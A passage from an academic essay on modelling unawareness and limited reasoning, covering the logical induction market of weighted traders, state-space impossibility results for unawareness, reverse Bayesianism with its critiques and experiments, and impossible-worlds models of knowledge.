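The weights limit what the firm can lose. A copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars before weighting, and so at most b × 2^(−(k + b)) dollars after it. Over all traders and budgets, the possible losses add up to at most

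(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ...) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

The first factor is the sum of 2^(−k) over all traders, and the second is the sum of b × 2^(−b) over all budgets. The $2 limit already covers traders that have not yet entered.

The algorithm repeats two steps each day. The firm combines the traders admitted so far into one strategy, and the market maker then sets that day's prices against it.

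### Why no trader exploits these prices

Suppose that trader k would exploit the market. Keeping it silent before day k changes its results by a limited amount, because it could have made only finitely many trades in that time, so it would still exploit the market. Then some copy of it, with a budget b, would do so too. The orders of that copy enter the firm's strategy with weight 2^(−(k + b)), and all the other copies together can lose at most $2, so

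firm's net worth ≥ 2^(−(k + b)) × copy's net worth − 2.

If the copy's possible net worth had no upper bound, the firm's would have no upper bound either. But the market maker keeps the firm's gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

By the same inequality, a copy always earns less than 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars. With a $1 budget, this limit is $12 for trader 1 and $6,144 for trader 10. The limit doubles with each place down the list, so the market may take much longer to correct a mistake that only a late trader can spot.

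The argument works with any positive weights, not just powers of two, as long as the sum of weight times budget over all copies is finite. That sum then replaces the $2. A more general version of the construction, which leaves computation aside, replaces the logical sentences with other spaces of possibilities, such as infinite sequences of real numbers.

### A late trader that bets on a pattern

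Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this. They can prove each case, such as "on input 7 the output is 0, 1 or 2", because running the program on that input settles it. A new case comes up every ten days, starting on day 1, and its proof arrives nine days later.

Only two traders deal in these sentences, and each trades a case only on the day it comes up. Trader 1 treats every case as a toss-up and orders 1/2 − p shares at price p. Trader 5 starts with $1 and spends nearly all its funds on each new case. It holds a little back because the budgeter would stop its $1 copy if that copy's losses could reach $1.

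On day 1 trader 5 is still silent, and the price is 50 cents. By day 11 it is active. The copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2, and those of trader 5 have a total weight of 1/32. If trader 5 spends w dollars, it buys w/p shares, and the two sets of orders cancel when

(1/32) × w/p = (1/2) × (p − 1/2), so that p = (1 + √(1 + w)) / 4.

With w = 1, the price is about 60 cents, and trader 5 buys 1.66 shares with its dollar. When the proof arrives on day 20, the shares are worth $1.66, which the trader spends on the next case.

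| Day the case comes up | Trader 5's funds | Price that day | Day of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50 cents | 10 |
| 11 | $1.00 | 60 cents | 20 |
| 21 | $1.66 | 66 cents | 30 |
| 31 | $2.52 | 72 cents | 40 |
| 51 | $4.49 | 84 cents | 60 |
| 71 | $6.10 | 92 cents | 80 |
| 101 | $7.36 | 97 cents | 110 |

By day 101 the reasoner gives a new case a probability of 0.97, nine days before she proves it and without a general proof of the pattern. Trader 5 started with a sixteenth of trader 1's weight and raised the price by reinvesting its winnings from trader 1.

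Trader 1 has lost only about 41 cents by the time the last of these proofs arrives, so its budgets have not yet limited it. If it kept losing in other trades, its $1 copy would stop first, then its $2 copy, and so on. The copies still trading after a loss of L whole dollars have a total weight of 2^(−(1 + L)), which halves with each further dollar lost. The budgets therefore have much the same effect as conditionalisation, which lowers the probability of a hypothesis as its predictions fail.

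The paper proves a general result of this kind, called provability induction. For any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out, however long their proofs are, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If this price fell below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and then look for the next such day. It would never have more than $1 at risk and would make at least 5 cents each time, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other threshold below $1, although the full proof has to replace this abrupt buying rule with a continuous one.

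The delay before the proofs can grow as fast as one likes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. In their telling, Hardy had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to trust new ones that he could not prove.

The prices approach the frequency with which similar sentences are true when there is no pattern to find. For example, every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" is either provable or refutable. If no efficient method predicts very late digits, the market prices such sentences at about 10 cents until it can determine whether they are true.

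In the example, trader 5's program bet on the pattern from the start, and its place on the list was fixed before the market opened, so no new idea arose on day 5. As the proofs came in, the market learned only that this program made money. This fits the fixed-prior view well, but it also shows how much the model assumes, because a mechanical listing of all programs replaces the step of coming up with the idea.

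### Two things that grow

The algorithm activates more traders and prices more sentences as it runs, and one could read either change as growing awareness.

There are n active traders on day n. On this reading, becoming aware means admitting a new line of reasoning, as when trader 5 introduced the bet on the pattern. The active traders then correspond to the set A of hypotheses that an agent using Solomonoff's rule has worked out so far, and each trader's weight, like each hypothesis's, is fixed long before it enters. The correspondence is imperfect because a trader doesn't have to assign probabilities. For example, the trader that compares a sentence with its double negation is more like a habit of checking than a theory.

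The set of priced sentences grows separately. Each day the algorithm outputs a belief state, which is a finite list of sentences with their probabilities. The market maker puts a sentence on the list only if that day's combined strategy trades in it, and every sentence off the list has price 0 by definition. Being off the list is closer to unawareness in the sense of having no attitude toward a sentence, and the list resembles Fagin and Halpern's list of the formulas an agent is aware of.

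A belief state, though, gives price 0 to both refuted sentences and unconsidered ones. A sentence and its negation can both be unlisted and so both have price 0, which makes no sense as an opinion about either. It is therefore better to treat the price of an unlisted sentence as missing.

These blanks do no lasting harm because the market maker computes new prices each day. A sentence can go from 0 to 60 cents overnight when a trader first orders it. If the market maker conditionalised yesterday's prices instead, a probability of 0 would be permanent.

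Either kind of growth can happen without the other. A new trader may trade only in sentences that already have prices, and an existing trader may place an order for a sentence that has never had one. In the example, a new case joined the list every ten days, even though both traders had entered by day 5.

Neither kind of growth is part of the criterion. A market, as defined, can price infinitely many sentences from the first day, and the criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, wherever it falls in the list of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems for all logical inductors, including any that do not admit traders one by one. This algorithm admits them gradually so that it can meet the criterion with a finite calculation each day. So within the model, newness comes entirely from limited computation. But this follows from the model's setup, in which the language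 and the list of programs are complete at the start, so it is not independent evidence that human unawareness works the same way.

### What the market offers the fixed-prior view

The procedure's clearest advantage over Solomonoff's rule is that a computer can run it, and it loses nothing in the long run as a result. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that can be disproved.

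These limiting prices also cover everything that Solomonoff's mixture covers. Add to the language a series of new symbols about which the axioms say nothing, and read them as a sequence of observed 0s and 1s. For every finite string s of such observations,

limiting price of s > C × M(s),

where M(s) is the probability that a universal semimeasure, the technical name for a mixture of Solomonoff's type, gives to s. C is a positive constant that is the same for every string. In the limit, then, the market never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of what the mixture gives it. The reverse is false, since there is no constant for which the mixture always keeps up with the market. One reason is that the limiting prices give a positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which no universal semimeasure does. No program can compute the limiting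 prices exactly, but the daily prices approach them.

The guarantees also cover hypotheses that have yet to arrive, a protection that the agent who overlooked the alternation in 10101010 lacked. The limit on the firm's losses and the proof that no trader exploits the market apply to every trader that will ever enter, so the reasoner does not have to start again when a new one arrives.

The reasoner's prices also come to reflect the revisions she expects to make. The paper shows that, for any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write out, the price of the nth sentence on day n gets arbitrarily close to the price she then expects it to have on a given later day. Once she has learned how her own prices behave, she won't price a sentence at 30 cents while expecting to price it at 60 cents tomorrow. She can expect further traders to change her mind, but she can't predict in which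 direction.

The market also needs no catch-all hypothesis. The traders still to come on day n have a total weight of 2^(−n), or 1/1024 on day 10, which is something like a reserve for the unknown. But they place no orders until they enter, so they do not affect that day's prices. The algorithm therefore never needs the probability of the evidence given a theory that nobody has formulated, a figure Salmon thought unobtainable.

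Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, meaning the limiting price of a sentence is above 0 unless the axioms refute it and below 1 unless they prove it. The proof uses a trader with only $1 to spend. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price of an unrefuted sentence approached 0, the trader would end up with any number of shares for less than $1. Some plausible assignment always makes the sentence true, so the possible value of the shares would have no upper bound, and the trader would exploit the market.

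The limiting price of an unrefuted sentence has a positive lower bound, which is higher for simpler sentences. If κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, this bound is C × 2^(−κ) for some positive constant C. Solomonoff's weights have the same form, but the algorithm reaches the bound through trading, without having to compute κ.

A further theorem covers whole theories, some of which need infinitely many axioms. If the reasoner gave each axiom of set theory an independent probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them were true would be 0, and she could never come to accept the theory. Logical inductors avoid this because, for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, their limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

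This means that a failure to think of a hypothesis is temporary. Even if a sentence in the language has had price 0 for a million days, it will have a positive price from some later day on, unless the axioms refute it.

### The price of these guarantees

The theorems do not specify when that later day will be. Nearly all of them describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. One theorem implies that the market would still be a logical inductor if someone replaced every price on day 23, or even on all of the first million days, with 0. The criterion therefore puts no limit on how bad the prices may be on any particular day, but anyone who has just thought of a hypothesis wants to know how probable it is now.

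There can be no general timetable either. If a program could name, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence was provable. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that was still too low after the day the program had named. We would eventually find a proof if the sentence was provable and such a price if it was not, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of an unprovable sentence below $1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can produce the timetable. This counts against West's suggestion that a person could deliberate until little unawareness remained, because on this model no computable rule determines in general how much deliberation is enough.

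The algorithm is also extremely slow. The market maker finds its prices by trying one set of fractions after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. The number of combinations doubles with each added sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and want readers to compare it with Solomonoff's theory rather than with working software.

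The algorithm does not direct its computation towards particular questions, and this is the limit that matters most for an account of discovery. A reasoner who cares about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot make the market focus on it. Trader k enters on day k whether or not the current prices are going wrong. People often come up with hypotheses because something has gone wrong, as when a physicist looks for a new theory to explain a puzzling measurement. In the market, the same failure would let some trader profit, but that trader would not enter any earlier.

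## Economic models in which the space of possibilities grows

In logical induction the language is complete before trading starts, whereas economists who study unawareness usually want to describe someone who lacks part of the language. Many of them have concluded from a short 1998 theorem that a model with a single set of possibilities cannot describe such a person.

### Watson and the silent night

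Economists write Ω for the state space and treat an event E as a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. The event ¬E is the set of states outside E. As in the usual model of knowledge, an agent knows E if E contains every state she considers possible, and what she considers possible can differ from state to state. The set of states in which she knows E is also an event, K(E), so one can ask whether she knows that she knows E.

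Some economists had hoped to represent unawareness in this framework by letting the agent overlook what her own situation implies. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate the idea with a house where the dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at intruding dogs. There are three states: a man broke in, a dog broke in, or nobody did. If Watson hears barking or howling, he realises who has come. If he hears nothing, he still considers all three states possible, whereas Holmes infers from the silence that nobody came.

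On a silent night, Watson does not know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he has not ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he knows that a man broke in. Someone who reasoned well and was merely uncertain would know that she did not know. Watson therefore seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

The resemblance fails at the next step, because the model makes Watson aware of being unaware of a human intruder. He is unaware of a human intruder only in the silent state, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event in this model. He is aware of that event because, in every state, he knows that he does not know that nobody came. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may know she is missing something, but they find it unreasonable that she could be aware of exactly what it is.

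Watson has all the concepts and evidence he needs, and only fails to draw an inference. So the example is an attempt to model unawareness as unfinished reasoning, and the theorem extends the objection to all models of the same general kind.

### The impossibility theorem

Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues require three conditions to hold for every event E, and otherwise leave open how U relates to K. A ⊆ B means that every state in A is also in B.

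**Plausibility** is the condition that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If the agent is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. Suppose a man is having a house built and has never thought that city regulations might forbid his planned driveway. He does not know that they forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know.

**KU introspection** is the condition that K(U(E)) = ∅, which means the agent never knows that she is unaware of the particular event E. The man may suspect that he has overlooked something, but he can't know that he is unaware of the regulations.

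**AU introspection** is the condition that U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), meaning that an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. For example, anyone who wonders whether he is unaware of the driveway regulations is already thinking about them.

The theorem also needs necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means the agent always knows the trivial event that one of the states is actual. This holds automatically in Watson's kind of model, because Ω contains every state he could consider possible.

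The proof, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, sets out in one line, is

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step is AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). The third holds because K(U(E)) is empty by KU introspection, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole space Ω. The last holds because the agent knows Ω in every state, by necessitation, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. She is therefore never unaware of anything.

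Dropping necessitation does not help much. Most models also assume monotonicity, meaning that an agent who knows an event knows every event that contains it. Since Ω contains every event, an agent who knows any event also knows Ω. But the first three steps of the proof show that an agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω, so she knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues found a three-state model that drops both assumptions, keeps their three conditions and lets an agent be unaware of some events while knowing others. They reject it because it violates a requirement they call weak necessitation. Someone who is aware of a claim should at least know that the claim implies itself. In a standard state space every tautology corresponds to the same event, Ω, so an agent who is aware of any claim should know Ω. Together with the three conditions, this requirement implies that an agent who is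 unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with real unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model, and proposes a revised version of that model. The second result limits this defence of the standard model, because a standard model that keeps the three conditions and allows partial unawareness must also violate weak necessitation. Someone in such a model would be aware of a claim without knowing that the claim implies itself.

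Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to two assumptions behind standard state spaces. The first is that every claim is either true or false in every state. The second is that whether an agent knows a claim, or is aware of it, depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest giving up the first, because a state in these models is both the analyst's description of how things might be and the agent's own. If the man has never thought of driveway regulations, the possibilities he has in mind do not include them. A claim about regulations is then neither true nor false in those possibilities, which is the central idea of the growing-space view.

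### A defence of the single space

Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem requires the three conditions to hold in every state of the model, including states that are there only to represent what the agent considers possible. They argue that KU introspection cannot reasonably hold in all of these. Suppose an agent is unaware of p. By AU introspection and plausibility, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of p. In these models, an agent who does not know a claim considers possible some state in which the claim is false. So she must consider possible a state in which she does know that she is unaware of p, and KU introspection forbids that state.

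Fritz and Lederman therefore require the conditions only in states that represent situations the analyst wants to describe. They give a model with three states in which all three conditions and necessitation hold in the state that represents such a situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. It may seem odd that she considers possible a state in which she knows exactly what she is unaware of. But Dekel and colleagues also allow odd states, in which a claim is neither true nor false. Both sides must let some law fail in the states that exist only in the agent's mind, but they disagree about which one.

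A single-space model can avoid the 1998 theorem this way, but Fritz and Lederman prove another theorem that needs only one state. Suppose that an agent who is aware of a claim's negation is also aware of the claim, and that one who is aware of a conjunction is aware of both halves. If she is aware of any event E, she is aware of Ω, because E is the same event as "E and Ω". Since Ω is the negation of the impossible event ∅, she is also aware of ∅. For any event F, ∅ is the same event as "∅ and F", so she is aware of every event.

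They avoid the problem by denying the condition on conjunctions for attending and conceiving, as in their example of the sheep and the black hole. They also doubt the original conditions. Plausibility implies that an agent is aware of everything she knows. But a person knows that there are more than four stars in the universe even when she is not attending to the number of stars. For processing, the sense closest to limited computation, they accept that standard state spaces may be inadequate. A fixed space therefore has more trouble with unfinished calculations than with missing concepts, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain missing concepts by unfinished calculations.

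Their account of decisions is close to the fixed-prior view in another way. The agent has probabilities for every event in the space but uses only those for the events she is attending to. Suppose she gives 0.3 to rain with wind, 0.2 to rain without wind, 0.1 to wind without rain and 0.4 to neither. While she thinks only about rain, she uses its probability of 0.5. When someone mentions wind, she already has a probability of 0.4 for it. This describes the diner who forgot the Mexican restaurant quite well. For a physicist in 1850, it would mean that the physicist already had a probability for general relativity but was not using it.

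### Several spaces ordered by richness

In *Interactive Unawareness* (working paper 2004, journal article 2006), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper replace the single space with several separate spaces, ordered by how much each can express. For example, a firm may face a lawsuit and may have made an innovation. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of answers to the two questions. Two smaller spaces are below it, one with only the states "innovation" and "no innovation" and the other with only "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit". The lowest space has one blank state, in which neither question arises.

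Projections connect the spaces by removing detail. "Innovation and no lawsuit" projects to "innovation" in one of the middle spaces and to "no lawsuit" in the other, and both of these project to the blank state. An event consists of some states in one space, together with every state in a richer space that projects to one of them. The event that there is an innovation therefore contains "innovation" in one of the middle spaces and the two states in the richest space that include an innovation.

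Its negation is the event that there is no innovation, which also contains three states. Heifetz and colleagues form it by taking the complement of the original event within the space where that event starts, then adding the more detailed versions of the states in that complement. Three of the nine states belong to neither event because the question of an innovation does not arise in them. Two of these cover only the lawsuit, and the third is blank.

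The true state may belong to a richer space than the states an agent considers possible. Suppose that, whatever is true of the firm, its owner considers only two states possible, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit". He is aware of the lawsuit and uncertain about it. He does not know that there is an innovation, and he does not know that he does not know, because none of the states he considers possible can express either claim. Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it.

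In their model, all three conditions and weak necessitation hold in every state. The proof of the impossibility theorem fails at its third step. K(U(E)) is still empty, but its negation now contains only the states that can express E, which are six of the nine when E is the innovation. The agent knows this negation exactly when she is aware of E. The argument therefore shows only that if she is unaware of E then she is unaware of E, which is not a contradiction.

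If we put all nine states into one ordinary space without changing what each agent considers possible, the theorem would apply again. The agents would also appear deluded, because the actual state would not be among those they consider possible. The multiple-space model avoids this by treating the poorer states as incomplete descriptions of the actual one.

### Perfect reasoning about what one can conceive

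The agents in this model make no mistakes within their own vocabulary. They know only true things, know every event that follows from one they know, and know what they know. If they are aware of an event but don't know it, they know that they don't. These idealisations make ordinary agents logically omniscient, but here they apply only to what the agent can express.

Heifetz and colleagues give an example of trade between such agents. A firm is worth 100, an innovation would add 10 and a lawsuit would subtract 10. The buyer has thought only of the innovation, so she considers the firm worth 100 or 110. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, so he considers it worth 90 or 100. At a price of 100, both strictly prefer to trade. Each believes that the other has thought of neither possibility and values the firm at 100, so neither finds the other's offer suspicious.

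A standard model rules out such a trade if its agents know only true things. If it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade at 100, the buyer's willingness implies that the firm is worth at least 100 in every relevant state, and the owner's willingness implies that it is worth at most 100. The firm is then worth exactly 100, so neither strictly prefers to trade. In the multiple-space model, they trade because each lacks a concept the other has, and neither has reasoned badly. But Fritz and Lederman have since built a single-space model with unawareness in which two people trade in the same way, so the example alone does not favour using several spaces.

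Heifetz and colleagues do not firmly separate a missing concept from unfinished reasoning. In their conclusion, they distinguish unawareness from ignorance, incomplete information and "faulty analysis", and their first example of unawareness is scientists before Newton had conceived of gravity. But their next example is mathematicians who are unaware of future proof techniques, which a defender of the fixed-prior view would count as unfinished reasoning. They also allow that people may be unaware because they lack resources, and they cite an early version of *Fact-Free Learning* for the idea that people who run out of computing power may arrive at different descriptions of the world. Their model specifies which vocabulary an agent has but does not explain why she has no more.

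Schipper writes in his survey that such models isolate unawareness from "other forms of logical non-omniscience". The word "other" implies that unawareness is itself a form of logical non-omniscience. The models still separate its effects from those of the other forms. Because the agents make no other mistakes, any unusual behaviour must come from what they have not conceived.

### Whether the extra spaces are necessary

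Two results weaken the argument that, because of the theorem, the space must grow. Halpern and Rêgo show that the logic of the multiple-space model differs from the standard logic of knowledge only in having a third truth value, "undefined". Adding an axiom that excludes this value restores the standard logic. Economists' multiple-space models can also express the same things about knowledge and awareness as some of Fagin and Halpern's models, which keep one full space and add a list for each agent. The theorem shows that a standard space needs some addition or exception to represent unawareness, and a list works as well as more spaces.

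Schipper prefers using several spaces because the agent herself can reason with part of such a model. In Fagin and Halpern's model, she may implicitly know something that is not on her list. Schipper compares this to Isaac Newton announcing that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. Showing the owner that model of his own situation would also tell him about the innovation. With several spaces, the owner can reason with the part of the model that contains only the lawsuit space and the blank space, which is his own view. Schipper admits that his complaint is not entirely fair to Fagin and Halpern, because implicit knowledge has a natural use in models of limited reasoning.

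Much the same complaint applies to a prior probability for relativity in 1687. A defender of the fixed-prior view would answer that Newton never held this prior, and that it is only the one he ought to have reached with unlimited computation.

The economists' models are compatible with this answer, because their collections of spaces have a richest member. Grant and Quiggin (2006), in *Learning and Discovery*, assign it to an outside observer with unlimited reasoning power, who can be thought of as having the knowledge and beliefs the agent would have without her cognitive limits. They still argue that discovery differs from Bayesian learning, because Bayesian learning eliminates possibilities, whereas discovery adds possibilities that the agent must then think about. Economists had no theory of discovery to match their theory of Bayesian learning.

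In one of their examples, discovery starts with a failure, which the market in logical induction could not represent. A researcher fires electrons at a thin sheet of metal to test a model of the atom. He expects the sheet either to absorb the electrons or to let them through. If it emits gamma rays instead, he faces an outcome he had not considered and may begin to wonder whether protons and neutrons have parts. If it emits none, the experiment goes as planned and he never learns that he had missed a possibility. What he becomes aware of therefore depends on the result of the experiment. Even here, the outside observer's larger space contained the gamma rays from the start.

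The agent's space of possibilities therefore grows, while the analyst's stays fixed. The two views disagree about whether the analyst's space comes with probabilities that the agent ought to adopt, but multiple-space models of knowledge contain no probabilities.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists who include probabilities in these models need a rule for revising them when the space of possibilities grows. The best-known rule is reverse Bayesianism, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (2013). Like conditionalisation, it keeps the probability ratios between old possibilities unchanged, but it applies when possibilities are added rather than removed. An agent who later ruled out the new possibilities would return to her old probabilities.

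Karni and Vierø build states from acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each available act would have. Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A or drug B, and each either works or does not. There are then four states: both work, only A works, only B works, or neither works. Suppose she assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

Her choices between bets can reveal these ratios. Suppose one ticket gives a 50% chance of a prize if both drugs work, and another gives the prize for certain if only B works. If she maximises expected utility and gives these states probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, she is indifferent between the tickets, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 × 0.2. Karni and Vierø assume that awareness growth leaves comparisons of this kind unchanged. Neither ticket gives a prize in a newly discovered state, so the discovery seems to give her no reason to prefer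 one to the other. If she remains indifferent, the ratio is still 2 to 1. The rule thus follows from a condition on her choices, which an observer could check without direct access to her probabilities.

New consequences and new acts change the space in different ways. Suppose the doctor learns that a drug may work but cause a rash. With two drugs and three possible consequences for each, there are now nine states, five of them new. The probabilities of the old states stay in the same ratios to one another, but their total must fall to leave some probability for the new states.

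| State | Before | If the new states get 20% | If the new states get 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs work | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Only A works | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Only B works | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Neither works | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The five new states together | – | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both later columns satisfy the rule, as would a column that gave the new states a total of 1% or 99%. The rule also doesn't specify how to divide that total among the five new states.

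Suppose instead that she learns of a third drug, C, and that the only consequences are still working and not working. Each old state splits in two, one in which C works and one in which it does not. The rule applies to each pair as a whole, and the pairs cover the entire space, so they keep the old probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This is like splitting "poems" into prose and verse. The rule does not determine how to divide each pair's probability between its two states, so the probability that C works could be anything from 0 to 1.

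In the example of the sequence 10101010, the fixed-prior view preserved the ratio between the old hypotheses, and it also determined the new hypothesis's weight. An agent who follows reverse Bayesianism needs another source for that weight.

Applications add further assumptions. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study a buyer who hires a contractor without having thought of all the costs he might have. The contractor can tell her about further possible costs before she offers terms. Besides reverse Bayesianism, Francetich and Schipper require her probabilities to be log-concave, which for evenly spaced cost levels means that the square of each level's probability is at least the product of its neighbours' probabilities. Suppose she gives 0.6 to a low cost and 0.4 to a medium one, and then hears of a high one. Because the medium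 cost is two thirds as probable as the low one, the high cost can be at most two thirds as probable as the medium one, which limits its probability to about 21%. This limit comes from log-concavity, and reverse Bayesianism alone would not give it.

Their model also shows that hearing of a possibility can itself be evidence. With three cost levels, a contractor at any of them gains by mentioning the high one, so the buyer learns nothing about his own level from the mention. With more levels, some cheaper contractors may prefer to keep quiet. If the contractor does disclose, the buyer can infer that he is not one of them, and she should not keep the old probability ratios that involve them. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the rule only to the cost levels she cannot rule out this way.

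### A coin with a lion on it

The philosopher Anna Mahtani objects to the rule itself in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). In her example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion. You give probability 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the coin landing with a lion face up. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should become less probable, which changes the ratio between two possibilities you had already conceived.

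Suppose Stonehenge should have probability 0.1. If we treat it as a new state alongside heads and the lion, the rule gives those two 0.45 each, which is wrong for a fair coin. The sensible probabilities are 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge.

A defender can reply that the old possibilities were heads and tails, and that the discovery splits tails in two, as the third drug split each of the doctor's states. The ratio of heads to tails then stays at 1 to 1, as it should. This gives the right numbers, but it relies on knowing that Stonehenge belongs under tails, which one knows from how coins work. Before the discovery, "tails" and "lion" were true in exactly the same states, so one could not tell from the old space or its probabilities which of them would keep its ratio to heads.

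The choice-based argument can't settle it either. Before the discovery, you were indifferent between a bet on heads and a bet on the lion. Afterwards, you should prefer the bet on heads, although neither bet pays if Stonehenge comes up. The condition that seemed harmless for the doctor's tickets fails here because the new possibility takes its probability from only one of the old ones. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a reasonable default when a new possibility competes equally with all the old ones, and someone has to judge whether it does.

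### Laboratory tests

Christoph Becker, Tigran Melkonyan and colleagues tested the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2020). In two preregistered experiments, they examined how participants revised their beliefs after encountering unforeseen events. The participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no good reason to foresee one.

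The first finding makes the rule more credible as a description of behaviour, although a group can also show no systematic departure from it when its members err in different directions. It doesn't favour either view of unawareness, because someone computing more of a fixed prior could preserve the same ratios. The second finding counts against the idea that people routinely set aside a noticeable probability for a catch-all. Experiments of this kind are also limited to surprises that participants can understand once they see them, so they resemble the case of the diner's forgotten restaurant more than the discovery of the electron.

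## Models that combine missing concepts with limited reasoning

The intermediate view holds that the diner who forgot a restaurant and the physicists who lacked the concept of the electron were in different conditions. If so, a model should allow an agent to lack a concept, fail to finish a calculation, or both, and should represent the two failings differently.

### Four ways to weaken an agent's knowledge

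Suppose a woman understands multiplication but has not worked out whether 391 is prime. Since 391 is 17 × 23, it is composite in every possible world, so the standard model of knowledge implies that she knows that it is composite. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of avoiding that result.

The syntactic approach lists the sentences an agent knows and leaves "391 is composite" off the list. In Fagin and Halpern's awareness approach, she knows a sentence only if it is on a list and also true in every world she considers possible. In the algorithmic approach, she has a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to any sentence, and she knows the sentences that get a "yes". The impossible-worlds approach adds worlds that break the laws of logic or arithmetic, so she can consider possible both a world in which 391 is composite and one in which it is prime, although the second could not exist.

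All four approaches, including awareness lists, can describe an agent who knows exactly the sentences in any given finite set. The awareness approach does this by having her consider no world possible, so her list alone determines what she knows.

The models are no longer equivalent once the agent has to consider at least one logically possible world. In an awareness model, everything she knows must then be true together in that world, so she cannot know both a claim and its negation. An impossible-worlds model has the same restriction, and also requires that if she knows that she knows a claim, she knows the claim. An awareness model does not require this, because the claim may be missing from the list of sentences she is aware of. Syntactic and algorithmic models have neither restriction, because what their agents know does not depend on the worlds.

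An awareness list can represent the effect of limited computation on what the woman knows, but not on how confident she is. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. In an awareness model, all of these worlds obey logic and arithmetic, so "391 is composite" has probability 1. Removing the sentence from her list means that she doesn't know it, but its probability is still 1. With impossible worlds, she can give 0.4 to the world in which 391 is prime and 0.6 to the world in which it is composite. Halpern and Pucella show that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation may then add up to more or less than 1, although the probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1.

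A model with impossible worlds can also represent a missing concept and distinguish it from limited reasoning. If the woman has no concept of a black hole, neither "there is a black hole" nor its negation is true in any world she considers possible. Both sentences therefore have probability 0, like a sentence that the market in logical induction has not yet priced. By contrast, "391 is prime" is true in one of the worlds she considers possible and false in another.

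It is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with every world that fits a rough description, then removing those that fail a simple test. For example, the numbers 391, 397 and 403 can be classed as prime or composite in eight ways, only one of which is arithmetically possible. Someone who has done no calculation keeps all eight. Finding that 17 divides 391 leaves four, and further calculation rules out others.

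### Having the concepts and having the answer

An awareness list based on an agent's concepts, which Halpern and Pucella call awareness generated by primitive propositions, can differ greatly from one based on what she can compute in a given time. Anyone who understands prime numbers has all the concepts in the sentence "2^24036583 − 1 is prime." The sentence is true, but the number has more than seven million digits, so a quick test will not show whether it is prime.

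A person can also be able to reach an answer without having all the concepts in it, which is the opposite of having the concepts but not the answer. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which William III of England knows that England can avoid a war with France but has no concept of nuclear war. If someone showed him the sentence "England can avoid a nuclear war with France, or it cannot", he might see from its form that it was true. Kubyshkina and Petrolo still count him as ignorant, because he could not have begun that reasoning himself.

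In their model, each basic proposition has a topic, and the topic of a longer sentence combines the topics of its parts. A person is ignorant of whether a claim is true if she does not grasp its topic, or if the worlds she considers possible include one where it is true and one where it is false. Suppose we use "and" to join the sentence about nuclear war to "England can avoid a war with France". The result is true in exactly the same worlds as the original, but William is ignorant only of whether the longer sentence is true.

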